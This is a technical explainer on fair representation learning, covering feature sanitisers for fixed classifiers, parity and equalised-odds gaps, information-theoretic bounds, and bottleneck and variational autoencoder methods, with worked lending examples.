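# Cleaning features before a fixed classifier: information-bottleneck and adversarial methods for fair representations

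## What does it mean to clean features before a fixed classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will default. It learns a rule from past cases and applies it to new people. If the past cases reflect discrimination, or if the rule fits one group better than another, the decisions can differ by sex, race or age even if no one intended it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to measure and reduce these differences.

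One branch of this research, usually called fair representation learning, changes the data that goes into the classifier. A learned map, the sanitiser, turns what is known about a person (the features, X) into cleaned features (Z). Z should reveal as little as possible about a sensitive attribute (S), such as sex or race, while still helping to predict the true outcome (the label, Y). The classifier then makes its prediction (Ŷ) from Z. The two main families of sanitiser are information-bottleneck methods, which limit how much information about S can pass into Z, and adversarial methods, which train the sanitiser against a second model that tries to guess S.

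### A model the buyer cannot retrain

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor. The bank can submit an applicant's features and receive a decision, but it has no access to the training data or the model's parameters. A year later, the bank finds that the model approves one group far more often than another. It cannot retrain the model without that access. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, developed a repair for purchased models like this one.

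Many organizations use AI models they did not build. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that, among US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from the company that supplies their patient-records software and 52% had models from other outside developers. About three quarters evaluated at least some of their models for bias, so many hospitals could find bias in a model they did not build. In finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that third-party implementations made up a third of all AI use cases, up from 17% two years earlier.

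### Why deleting the sensitive column fails

Simply removing S from the model's inputs rarely works, because other features can stand in for it. Postcode is the standard example. In the United States, where people live correlates with their ethnicity, and lenders once used neighbourhood to refuse loans by race, a practice known as redlining. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) describes a more recent case, in which Amazon introduced free same-day delivery but left predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities out of the service area.

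Features that carry S in this way are called proxies, and there are many of them. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, list occupation, working hours, income and the wording of a CV as proxies for gender, and personality-test results as a proxy for disability. Most of these are also legitimately relevant to the decision, so a lender that deleted every column correlated with S would have little information left to base its decisions on. Deletion is also awkward with a purchased model, because if the model expects a column for sex, the lender has to put something in it.

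### Two ways to measure the gap

The bank's complaint needs a number. The counts below are invented, with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 8 | 6 |
| All approvals | 56 | 30 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions. Here the rates are 56% and 30%, so the gap is 26 percentage points. This measure does not depend on who would have repaid.

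The equalised-odds gap measures how much approval rates differ between groups among people with the same true outcome. Among people who would repay, the model approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so the true-positive rates differ by 20 points. Among those who would default, it approves 20% of group A and 10% of group B, so the false-positive rates differ by 10 points. Authors may report both differences, only the larger, or the average.

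Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. Suppose the bank approved 80% of group B's repayers and 20% of its defaulters, as in group A. The equalised-odds gap would be zero, but the bank would approve 32 + 12 = 44 people in group B and 56 in group A, leaving a demographic parity gap of 12 points. This gap remains because the groups have different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, and it is 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

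Both measures are easy to check and require no assumptions about the data, which explains much of their popularity. But as Chouldechova and Roth (2018) point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, they protect only the average member of a group, so neither guarantees anything to a particular applicant.

### Before, during or after training

Surveys group fairness methods by when they act. In-processing methods change training, typically by adding a fairness term to the quantity that training optimises. The bank can't use these because it has no access to training. Post-processing methods change the outputs of a finished model, for instance by setting a different score threshold for each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls post-processing the ideal choice for proprietary or legacy systems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints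 Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates it for much the same reason, since vendors retrain on their own schedule and anyone can add a threshold afterwards. Pre-processing methods, which include feature cleaning, change the data.

Some methods are borderline cases, such as *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026), which queries an unchanged classifier twice, once with the person's real S and once with S flipped, and averages the two predictions. This removes the direct effect of S but does not address proxies for S. If the classifier does not take S as an input, the two predictions are identical.

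*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) states that post-processing, such as adjusting the bank's thresholds, is provably optimal where the law and the circumstances allow S to be used at the moment of decision. The only advantage it presents as unique to cleaned features is organisational: one party can handle S while another makes the decisions. Anyone who has S, is free to use it and needs to fix a single model should probably try adjusting thresholds first.

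### Frozen and refitted classifiers

Pre-processing as most surveys describe it does not solve the bank's problem either, because someone still has to train a model. Caton and Haas describe its main idea as training a model on a "repaired" data set. Authors who call the approach model-agnostic usually mean that any type of model can be trained on the cleaned data.

A "fixed classifier" can mean two different settings, which the literature often conflates. In the frozen setting, a vendor has already trained the classifier on the original features X, and the cleaned features Z replace X at decision time without any change to the classifier's parameters. In the refitted setting, the type of classifier stays the same, such as logistic regression, but someone trains it afresh on Z. *FARE* (2022) describes the refitted setting, in which a data producer publishes Z and any number of data consumers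 train their own classifiers on it. An author can say in either setting that the method "does not modify the classifier", but a good result in one is weak evidence of a good result in the other.

Z must have the same format as the frozen classifier's training data, with the same columns in the same order and, for example, income in pounds and employment status drawn from a fixed list. Its values must stay within the ranges that the training data covered, and they must also combine in ways that resemble the training data. A cleaned record that describes a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment passes a range check on every column, but it is so unlike the training data that its score means very little.

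In return, the fairness target is narrower, because the sanitiser only has to even out one fixed classifier's outputs on Z across values of S. If the classifier gives no weight to a column, traces of S in that column cannot affect its decisions.

If the classifier is refitted to Z instead of held fixed, Z can take any form, even twenty unlabelled numbers, because the new classifier will learn how they relate to Y. But whoever builds the sanitiser does not know which classifier will come next, and a new one can use any trace of S that helps it predict Y. Z itself therefore has to be close to independent of S.

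### Who sees the sensitive attribute

The division of labour that Cerrato and colleagues single out has motivated the field from early on. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) describe it for lending in *Provably Fair Representations*. A credit bureau is the data producer, a bank is the data user and a government authority is the regulator. The bureau sees X and S, learns the sanitiser from them and passes only cleaned data to the bank, which trains its own model on that data and its own repayment records. When a new applicant arrives, the bureau cleans the features and the bank uses them to make its decision. The bureau gives the regulator guarantees about fairness and gives the bank guarantees about how useful the data remain.

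The bureau never needs to see who repaid, which is realistic, since those records belong to the bank. McNamara and colleagues leave the labels unchanged because a bank that profits from accurate predictions has no reason to predict labels that someone else has altered. They use the term "cost of mistrust" for whatever is lost by using this scheme instead of a single trusted party that sees everything.

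The arrangement works only if Z is clean enough that the bank cannot discriminate even if it tries. A bank could also game the check by testing Z with a weak model, which makes the data look fairer than they are. Chouldechova and Roth warned in 2018 that a user with a more powerful model than the one used for cleaning may be able to recover S. *FARE* addresses this concern with a certificate, an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any classifier trained on Z.

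The worry is smaller with a frozen classifier, because the bank trains nothing on Z. But if the bank stores the cleaned records and shares them with another department, that department can still train any model on them.

### Learned prototypes

The modern line of work starts with Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. They imagined an impartial party that builds the map and a vendor that has to work from its output. Their sanitiser places K prototypes in the feature space, each a sort of invented typical person $v_k$, and describes every real person by closeness to them:

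$$P(Z=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(x, v_k))}{\sum_j \exp(-d(x, v_j))}$$

Here $d$ is a distance, so nearby prototypes get high probabilities. A person becomes a list of K probabilities that add up to one. Training moves the prototypes around to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

- $L_z$ compares the two groups' average probability for each prototype and adds up the absolute differences.
- $L_x$ is the squared error when the method rebuilds each person as a blend of prototypes, weighted by the probabilities.
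- $L_y$ is the error in predicting the label from the probabilities.

The reconstruction loss also serves fairness. Under parity alone, an employer could deliberately interview unqualified members of a protected group, expecting them to fail. Keeping information about X makes similar people more likely to get similar decisions.

In this method, Z can be either the list of probabilities or the rebuilt record of the person. The probabilities are a new code, so only a refitted classifier can use them. The rebuilt record keeps the original feature format, so a frozen classifier could in principle accept it, although blending prototypes may produce someone who is 40% employed and 60% retired.

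On the Adult dataset (45,222 people, with income above $50,000 as the label and sex as S), the largest group difference for any prototype was 0.0027. To test reuse separately, Zemel and colleagues removed age from the features, trained a new sanitiser with income still as the label, and then fitted a linear predictor of age to its probabilities. Compared with predicting age directly from the features, accuracy dropped by less than 7% and the demographic parity gap by more than 97%. These strong results depend on the predictor being linear. When a prediction is a weighted sum of the probabilities, groups with equal average probabilities also get equal average predictions. But the probabilities can still be spread differently within each group, and a non-linear step, even turning a predicted probability into a yes or a no, can turn that difference into a gap between the groups' average predictions.

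### Rank-preserving repair

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used a more direct method, with no prototypes or training loop. It repairs one numerical feature at a time. For each person, the method finds their rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values. After a full repair, the feature has the same distribution in each group, and everyone keeps their rank within their own group. The sanitiser is group-aware, meaning that it needs each person's S.

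In their illustration, women's made-up SAT scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After repair, the scores for both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man's score of 500 and a woman's score of 750 both become 625.

Whether the classifier is frozen matters in this example. Suppose a college has equal numbers of male and female applicants and admits anyone scoring above 600. Using the original scores, it admits about 31% of the women and almost none of the men, or roughly 15% of all applicants. Using the repaired scores, it admits just under 5% of each group, which closes the demographic parity gap but cuts admissions by about two thirds. If the college could refit its rule, it would lower the cut-off to about 550 and fill its places again. If the rule is frozen, the sanitiser would have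 to aim for scores that suit the existing cut-off.

Feldman and colleagues also allow partial repair, which trades fairness against accuracy by moving each value only a fraction λ of the way to its repaired value. The method handles only features with a natural order, so they dropped unordered categorical columns from their data, but a frozen classifier may need those columns. The method also repairs each column separately, so combinations of repaired columns can still reveal S.

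Feldman and colleagues fitted classifiers on repaired versions of Adult and of a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, with age as S. They measured utility as one minus the error rate averaged over the two outcome classes. Full repair lowered utility from about 74% to 72% on Adult, and from about 72% to 50% on German credit, which is no better than guessing. They suspected that the difference came from the data, since other fairness methods showed a similar decline on German credit.

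Feldman and colleagues tested a fixed classifier on a firefighters' promotion exam taken by 118 candidates, the subject of the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They repaired the scores but kept the rule that a combined score of 70% makes a candidate eligible. Repair brought the ratio of the two groups' pass rates above 80%, the threshold that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates. They had no independent record of who would make a good officer, so they treated the rule's decisions on the unrepaired scores as the truth. Utility therefore measures agreement with those decisions and cannot show whether the repaired scores would have promoted better or worse firefighters.

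## How does leftover dependence turn into discrimination?

Cleaning usually leaves some statistical dependence between Z and S. This dependence is harmless by itself, but a classifier that uses Z can approve the groups at different rates. The size of the difference depends on the classifier and on how far apart the groups' distributions of Z are.

### One feature, two sanitisers

In a simple example, a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two groups and knows one yes-or-no fact, X, about each person. X = 1 for 70% of group A and 30% of group B. We assume that X predicts repayment perfectly (Y = X) and that the lender's fixed classifier approves exactly the people with X = 1. The classifier makes no errors, and its demographic parity gap is 0.4.

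Mutual information measures how much X reveals about S. Half of all applicants have X = 1, so

$$I(X;S) = 0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.119 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing S outright would be worth 1 bit, so X gives away about 12% of it.

A group-blind sanitiser placed before the classifier has no access to group membership, so it applies the same rule to everyone. If it flips each person's value with probability 0.25, the share of people with Z = 1 becomes 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6 in group A and, by the same calculation, 0.4 in group B. A group-aware sanitiser can make the share 0.5 in both groups by changing 2/7 of the ones in group A to zeros and 2/7 of the zeros in group B to ones, which alters the value for 20% of each group.

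| | Original feature | Group-blind | Group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group B | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| I(Z;S), in bits | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the fixed classifier | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The group-aware sanitiser is both fairer and more accurate, because most of the group-blind sanitiser's changes cancel out. In group A, random flipping takes approval away from 17.5% of people and gives it to another 7.5%, so a quarter of the group gets a wrong decision but the approval rate falls by only 10 points. The group-aware sanitiser changes values in only one direction within each group, so every error it causes narrows the gap. If it stopped at a gap of 0.2, its accuracy would be 0.9.

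No other group-blind sanitiser does better here. Let $a$ be the chance that someone with X = 0 receives Z = 1, and $b$ the chance for someone with X = 1. The gap is then 0.4 × |b − a| and the accuracy is 0.5 + (b − a)/2. Closing the gap requires a = b, which makes Z independent of X and reduces the accuracy to 0.5. The group-aware sanitiser's accuracy of 0.8 is the highest any classifier with equal approval rates can reach on this population, by the lower bound on error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019).

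The drawback of group-awareness is that it treats identical applicants differently. An applicant with X = 1 always keeps that value in group B but loses it two times in seven in group A. A lender that isn't allowed to use S when making decisions can't run this sanitiser.

Knowing S also matters less when the features already reveal it. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) gave an example with two numerical features. The second feature clusters around 3 in one group and −3 in the other, and the label is positive when both features have the same sign. Their group-aware map reverses the signs of both features for one group, which hides S completely and leaves the label perfectly predictable. But a group-blind map can do the same by multiplying both features by the sign of the second, since that sign almost always identifies the group. In the lender's example, X is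 the only feature available, and it identifies the group just 70% of the time.

Real data seem to fall in between. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, 2019) trained sanitisers on the Adult dataset with and without access to sex. The original features predict sex with about 85% accuracy. At the same level of concealment, access to sex seemed to help only when the sanitiser kept income predictions at least 83% accurate, close to the 84.5% that the original features gave.

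### Why independence closes the gap for every classifier

The group-aware sanitiser's zero gap does not depend on the lender's particular rule. To see why, split a group's approval rate according to the value of Z:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=s) = \sum_z P(\hat Y=1 \mid Z=z, S=s)\,P(Z=z \mid S=s)$$

Because the classifier reads only Z, S makes no further difference to the decision once z is known, so the first factor is just $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Z=z)$. If Z and S are independent, the second factor is $P(Z=z)$. The right-hand side then doesn't depend on s, so both groups have the same approval rate. This holds for any classifier that reads only Z, including a neural network or a lender actively trying to discriminate.

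Kairouz and colleagues prove the same result with the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing cannot add information:

$$I(\hat Y;S) \le I(Z;S)$$

If the right-hand side is zero, the left-hand side must be zero too, and the decisions are independent of S.

The guarantee fails if the classifier receives anything about the person besides Z. A lender that cleans nine columns and passes the tenth through unchanged must count the tenth as part of Z. Separate approval thresholds for each group also break the guarantee, because the decision then depends on S directly.

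Exact independence is also rare. *FairNVT* (2026), which cleans the internal features of image classifiers, calls it generally unattainable in practice. The data-processing inequality still holds when some dependence remains, but Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that it does not by itself bound the parity gap. It limits how much information the decisions carry about the protected attribute, and a further step is needed to turn that into a limit on the difference in approval rates.

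### Total variation and the best possible probe

The most direct limit comes from total variation distance. Any yes-or-no classifier divides the possible values of Z into those it approves and those it rejects. Its parity gap is the difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to the approved set. Total variation distance, $d_{TV}$, is the largest such difference over all possible sets, so no classifier can have a larger gap:

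$$\text{parity gap} \le d_{TV}(Z_A, Z_B) = \tfrac12\sum_z \left|P(z \mid A) - P(z \mid B)\right|$$

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) used this bound to justify adversarial training. In the lender's example, the distance is 0.4 before cleaning and 0.2 after random flipping. The fixed classifier's gap equals the distance in both cases, so the lender is already using the most unequal rule the feature allows.

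The same number determines how well a probe can recover S. Balanced accuracy is a probe's accuracy in each group, averaged over the two groups, so guessing scores 0.5. As Balunović and colleagues show, the best possible probe looks at each z and names the group in which that value is more likely. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA}^* = \frac{1 + d_{TV}}{2}$$

and therefore the parity gap is at most 2 × BA* − 1. For the original feature, the best probe guesses group A whenever X = 1 and is right 70% of the time, which gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. After random flipping it is right 60% of the time, and after group-aware cleaning 50%.

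The classifier with the largest parity gap is the same function as the best probe for S. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap equals |Cov(Ŷ,S)| / Var(S), where Cov is covariance and Var is variance. A lender that wanted the largest possible gap would predict S as well as it could and approve the people it placed in one group.

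If a trained probe reaches 55% balanced accuracy, the bound implies that some classifier has a gap of at least 10 points, but another could still have a gap of 40 if the probe is much weaker than the best possible one. *FARE* notes that the best probe and the total variation distance are hard to estimate accurately in general. Its sanitiser avoids the problem by sorting people into a limited number of cells, so that anyone with enough data can count the members of each group in each cell and calculate how far off the counts might be.

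### From mutual information to the parity gap

Many methods reduce I(Z;S) instead of total variation distance, so it helps to know what a given amount of information permits. For two groups of equal size the derivation is short. The overall distribution of Z is the average of the two group distributions, and mutual information is the average divergence of each group from it:

$$I(Z;S) = \tfrac12 D(Z_A \,\|\, Z) + \tfrac12 D(Z_B \,\|\, Z)$$

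Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Pinsker's inequality states that D, in nats, is at least twice the squared total variation distance. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.) Each group is half as far from the average as it is from the other group, so each divergence is at least $2(d_{TV}/2)^2 = d_{TV}^2/2$. Hence I(Z;S) is at least $d_{TV}^2/2$, and

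$$\text{parity gap} \le d_{TV} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;S)}$$

The original feature carries 0.119 bits (0.082 nats) of information about S, which limits the gap to at most 0.406. The true gap is 0.4. After random flipping, the limit is 0.201 and the true gap is 0.2. McNamara and colleagues give a slightly tighter limit, based on the uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known, and in this example it equals the true gap in both cases. They offer it partly because it avoids turning estimated probabilities into yes-or-no guesses about S, a step that can magnify small estimation errors.

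The limit on the gap scales with the square root of the leftover information, so even a little information can be harmful. Cutting the information to a quarter only halves the limit, and 0.005 nats still allows a gap of up to 10 points.

The limit also depends on group sizes. If a share π of people belong to one group, the same steps give a limit of $\sqrt{I(Z;S)/(2\pi(1-\pi))}$, which grows as the groups become less equal in size. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of applicants and Z identifies its members perfectly. The mutual information is only 0.056 nats, because there was little uncertainty about S to begin with. The equal-groups formula would wrongly give a maximum gap of 0.33, when a classifier could approve everyone in one group and no one in the other, a gap of 1.

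Real features can be much further from the limit than the lender's are. Luo and colleagues used a plot that Gupta and colleagues had made for Adult, in which features with about 0.035 nats of information gave a parity gap of about 0.15. The formula of Gupta and colleagues guarantees a gap that small only below about 0.0025 nats. Some of this looseness is avoidable, because Gupta and colleagues' proof uses a distance between groups that is twice the total variation distance. Removing the extra factor of two raises the threshold to about 0.010 nats, which is still less than a third of 0.035. Part of the remaining difference may come from the classifiers, since an ordinary income classifier need not have the largest parity gap that the features allow.

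Luo and colleagues also used the original formula as a training constraint on Adult. To keep the gap at or below 0.2, they had to hold information below 0.0044 nats. The resulting gaps were near zero and the classifiers predicted relatively poorly, so the constraint had removed far more than the target required.

### Invariance within each outcome

So far the target has been an equal distribution of Z across whole groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, call this marginal invariance and contrast it with class-conditional invariance, which asks for equal distributions among people with the same true label:

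- Marginal invariance: P(Z | S) = P(Z), which gives demographic parity.
- Class-conditional invariance: P(Z | S, Y) = P(Z | Y), which gives equalised odds.

The proof for equalised odds applies the earlier argument separately to each label. Among people who would repay, a group's approval rate is the sum over z of $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid S=s, Y=1)$. If the last factor is the same in both groups for every z, so are the true-positive rates. The same argument with Y = 0 gives equal false-positive rates. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) writes the condition for both labels as I(Z;S | Y) = 0. When some dependence remains, Madras and colleagues bound the sum of the two error-rate differences by the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z among people with Y = 0, plus the same distance among people with Y = 1.

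In the lender's example, the original feature already has class-conditional invariance, because everyone who would repay has X = 1 and everyone who would default has X = 0, whichever group they are in. Random flipping preserves this, with a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25% in both groups. The group-aware sanitiser breaks it by giving group A a true-positive rate of 71% and group B 100%, and by raising group B's false-positive rate to 29% while group A's stays at zero. Reducing I(Z;S) to zero therefore created an equalised-odds gap. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) states that its information-reducing method encourages demographic parity but makes no such claim for equalised odds.

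A small formula connects the two kinds of fairness. If both groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), then

$$\text{parity gap} = |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \times |\text{difference in base rates}|$$

For random flipping, this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The first factor can't exceed 1, so a classifier with equalised odds never has a larger parity gap than a perfect classifier. This result appears in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019).

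The formula also shows why features cannot satisfy both kinds of invariance and still be useful when base rates differ. Marginal invariance makes the left-hand side zero for every classifier, so the true-positive and false-positive rates must be equal. Every classifier then approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, which means Z carries no information about Y. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) states this as an impossibility theorem for fair features.

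### Fair decisions on features that reveal S

Independence between Z and S guarantees a zero gap, but the converse is false. For example, suppose a second column that records S is added to the group-aware sanitiser's output. The lender's fixed classifier doesn't use the new column, so its gap is still zero, even though Z now reveals S completely.

A refitted classifier can behave differently on the same two columns. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Among people whose first column is 1, everyone in group A repays but only 60% of group B do, because the sanitiser changed the column to 1 for some of group B's defaulters. The bank therefore approves the half of group A whose first column is 1 and nobody in group B. The gap is 0.5, which is worse than before any cleaning. Without the second column, the bank couldn't tell the groups apart. It would approve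 everyone whose first column is 1, since 80% of them repay, and both groups would be approved at the same rate.

Even a fixed classifier that uses the revealing information can be fair by coincidence. Suppose half of group A scores 40 and half scores 80, while group B splits evenly between 55 and 65. The score identifies everyone's group, yet a cut-off of 60 approves half of each. If the vendor raises the cut-off to 70, group B's approval rate drops to zero. A fairness check is therefore valid only for the classifier and cut-off tested, and it needs repeating after any change.

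This is also why a successful probe is weak evidence of discrimination. Parikh and colleagues argue that features which encode only what the task needs can still reveal S, because the outcome itself differs between groups, and their experiments on tabular and chest X-ray data support this. For example, a probe recovers S from the lender's original feature 70% of the time, but the classifier makes no errors in either group. Whether its 40-point parity gap is unfair depends on which measure the lender ought to meet, which can't be determined by probing.

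If the lender wants features that are as clean as its decisions are fair, it can always publish only the decisions. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) proves that for any classifier there is a two-valued Z whose total variation distance between groups is no larger than the classifier's parity gap, and from which a new classifier can predict Y at least as accurately. The decision Ŷ is such a Z, but it is of little use for predicting anything other than Y.

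## How do information-bottleneck methods remove sensitive information?

Like publishing only the decision, information-bottleneck methods compress each person's record, but they let the designer choose how much information the representation Z keeps. Most also give the sensitive attribute S separately to the model that reconstructs the record, so Z doesn't need to contain it.

### The bottleneck and the privacy funnel

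Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code for one signal that keeps as much information as possible about another. One of their examples is the information that a picture of a face gives about the person's name. With features X, label Y and code Z, the problem is

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Z) \le R$$

R is a limit, such as 3 bits per person. A common variant drops the limit and maximises I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z), where a larger β means more compression.

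This objective does not protect S. Postcode helps to predict repayment, so even a tightly compressed code may keep it, along with what it reveals about race. A fair version limits I(Z;S) instead of I(X;Z). The code can then keep details unrelated to S, because the limit applies only to information about the group.

The drawback is that I(Z;S) is much harder to compute. The designer knows how the sanitiser turns one person's X into Z, but I(Z;S) depends on the distribution of Z across a whole group. That distribution averages over everyone in the group, and it usually has no formula when the sanitiser is a neural network.

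The privacy funnel, which dates from 2014, does without a label. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, give the standard definition, in which Z must keep at least r bits about X and reveal as little as possible about S:

$$\min\; I(Z;S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Z) \ge r$$

This suits a data owner who doesn't know what later users will want to predict. But Z can't always hide S completely, because I(Z;S) is at least I(X;Z) − H(X|S), where H(X|S) is the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known. In the earlier example of a lender with one yes-or-no feature, H(X|S) is 0.881 bits. Passing X on unchanged keeps 1 bit, so the lower bound is 0.119 bits, which is exactly how much X reveals about S.

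### Why the decoder receives S

The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split what Z reveals about X and S together:

$$I(Z;\{X,S\}) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;S \mid X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X \mid S)$$

A group-blind sanitiser computes Z from X alone, possibly with random noise. For anyone who already knows X, S then adds nothing about Z, so I(Z;S | X) = 0 and

$$I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid S)$$

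The leakage is what Z reveals about X, minus what Z would still reveal about X to someone who knew S. The lender's example shows this identity holding, and also how it fails when the sanitiser uses S. All values are in bits.

| | Random flipping (group-blind) | Group-aware repair | Z is a copy of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;X) | 0.189 | 0.278 | 0.119 |
| I(Z;S given X) | 0 | 0.118 | 0.881 |
| I(Z;X given S) | 0.160 | 0.396 | 0 |
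| I(Z;S) | 0.029 | 0 | 1 |

For random flipping, 0.189 − 0.160 gives the correct leakage of 0.029 bits. If Z is a copy of S, the short identity gives 0.119 bits, but the true leakage is 1 bit. A method whose sanitiser takes S as input therefore has to use I(Z;{X,S}) instead of I(Z;X).

The identity suggests a way to reduce leakage without measuring it. *Fair Representations by Compression* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2021) describes a sanitiser with an encoder that turns X into Z and a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and S. Since the decoder already has S, storing S in Z uses space without improving the reconstruction, so compressing Z removes this redundant information first.

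How strongly to compress is a separate choice. Suppose training minimises βI(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S), where β is the price of each unit of information in the code. Substituting the identity turns this into

$$I(Z;S) - (1-\beta)\,I(Z;X)$$

For β between 0 and 1, this objective is the penalty form of the privacy funnel. At β = 0, the code can store S without penalty. At β = 1, only leakage counts, so an empty code scores as well as any useful code that is independent of S. When β is above 1, the best code is empty.

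Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *SoFaiR*, prove a closely related result, that the least possible leakage follows directly from the curve that gives the fewest bits needed for each level of reconstruction error. With the best possible encoder, leakage falls to zero at the point on the curve that corresponds to β = 1, but a trained encoder may still leak there.

### Training a noisy code

Training replaces both information terms with quantities that a neural network can compute. For each person in a batch:

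1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the code.
2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder reads z and s and outputs a probability for each possible value of each original feature.
4. The program adds the reconstruction loss, −log q(x | z, s), to β times a compression cost, and adjusts both networks to lower the total.

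The compression cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's code distribution and a fixed reference, usually the standard normal. For one unit of the code it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

The penalty is ½(1 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.693) = 0.597 nats for a unit with mean 1 and variance 0.5. It is zero for a unit with mean 0 and variance 1, but such a unit is pure noise.

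The average cost over everyone is at least I(X;Z). If the code has mean 1 for half of all people and −1 for the other half, with variance 0.5 throughout, the average cost is 0.597 nats and I(X;Z) is about 0.50 nats. If the mean is 1 for everyone, the average cost is still 0.597 nats, even though the code contains no information about anyone. The excess over I(X;Z) measures how far the overall distribution of Z is from the reference.

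The reconstruction loss supplies the other half of the identity. A decoder that reconstructs X well from Z and S shows that Z holds a lot of information beyond S. Together the two terms give an upper bound on leakage:

$$I(Z;S) \le \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] + \mathbb{E}[-\log q(x \mid z,s)] - H(X \mid S)$$

H(X | S) is a property of the data, so the training loss can omit it. But its value is usually unknown, so the designer can't tell from a low loss how many nats of leakage remain. The bound also applies only to averages over the whole population, and a network that has memorised its training data can make the bound look lower than it is.

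### The variational fair autoencoder

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) introduced an early method of this kind in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*. They assume that two independent sources, S and Z, generate each person's features X. Their encoder estimates Z from X and S, and their decoder reconstructs X from Z and S. Since the encoder uses S, this sanitiser is group-aware.

The assumption of independence does not make the learned codes independent. The KL term pulls every code towards the same reference distribution, but the other terms pull codes apart, and if Y is correlated with S the remaining differences can follow group lines. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the codes of the two groups:

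$$\text{penalty} = \overline{k(z_A, z_A')} + \overline{k(z_B, z_B')} - 2\,\overline{k(z_A, z_B)}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of people, and $k(z,z') = e^{-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2}$ is close to 1 for similar codes and close to 0 for distant ones. With enough data, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For example, suppose group A's codes are 0 and 2 and both of group B's codes are 1. The averages are equal, so a method that compares only means, such as the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, would detect no difference. But with γ = 1, the penalty is 0.51 + 1 − 0.74 = 0.77. Comparing every pair is slow for large batches, so Louizos and colleagues used an approximation based on 500 random features.

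When the sensitive attribute S and the label Y are correlated, a code learned without labels can lose most of what predicts Y. The label-aware version of the method therefore adds a second layer that ties the code to Y, and trains both layers together.

### Removing S from the encoder

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) used the identity to build a group-blind sanitiser, whose encoder reads only X. The decoder needs S only during training, so the finished sanitiser works on applicants whose group is unknown.

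They also changed the compression penalty. They compare each person's code with the codes of everyone else in the batch, rather than with a fixed reference, and average the KL divergences. A code that is the same for everyone then incurs no penalty, but the average can greatly overstate the information in a code that varies. In the example with means of 1 and −1, the pairwise average is 2 nats, compared with 0.597 for the fixed reference and about 0.50 for the true value.

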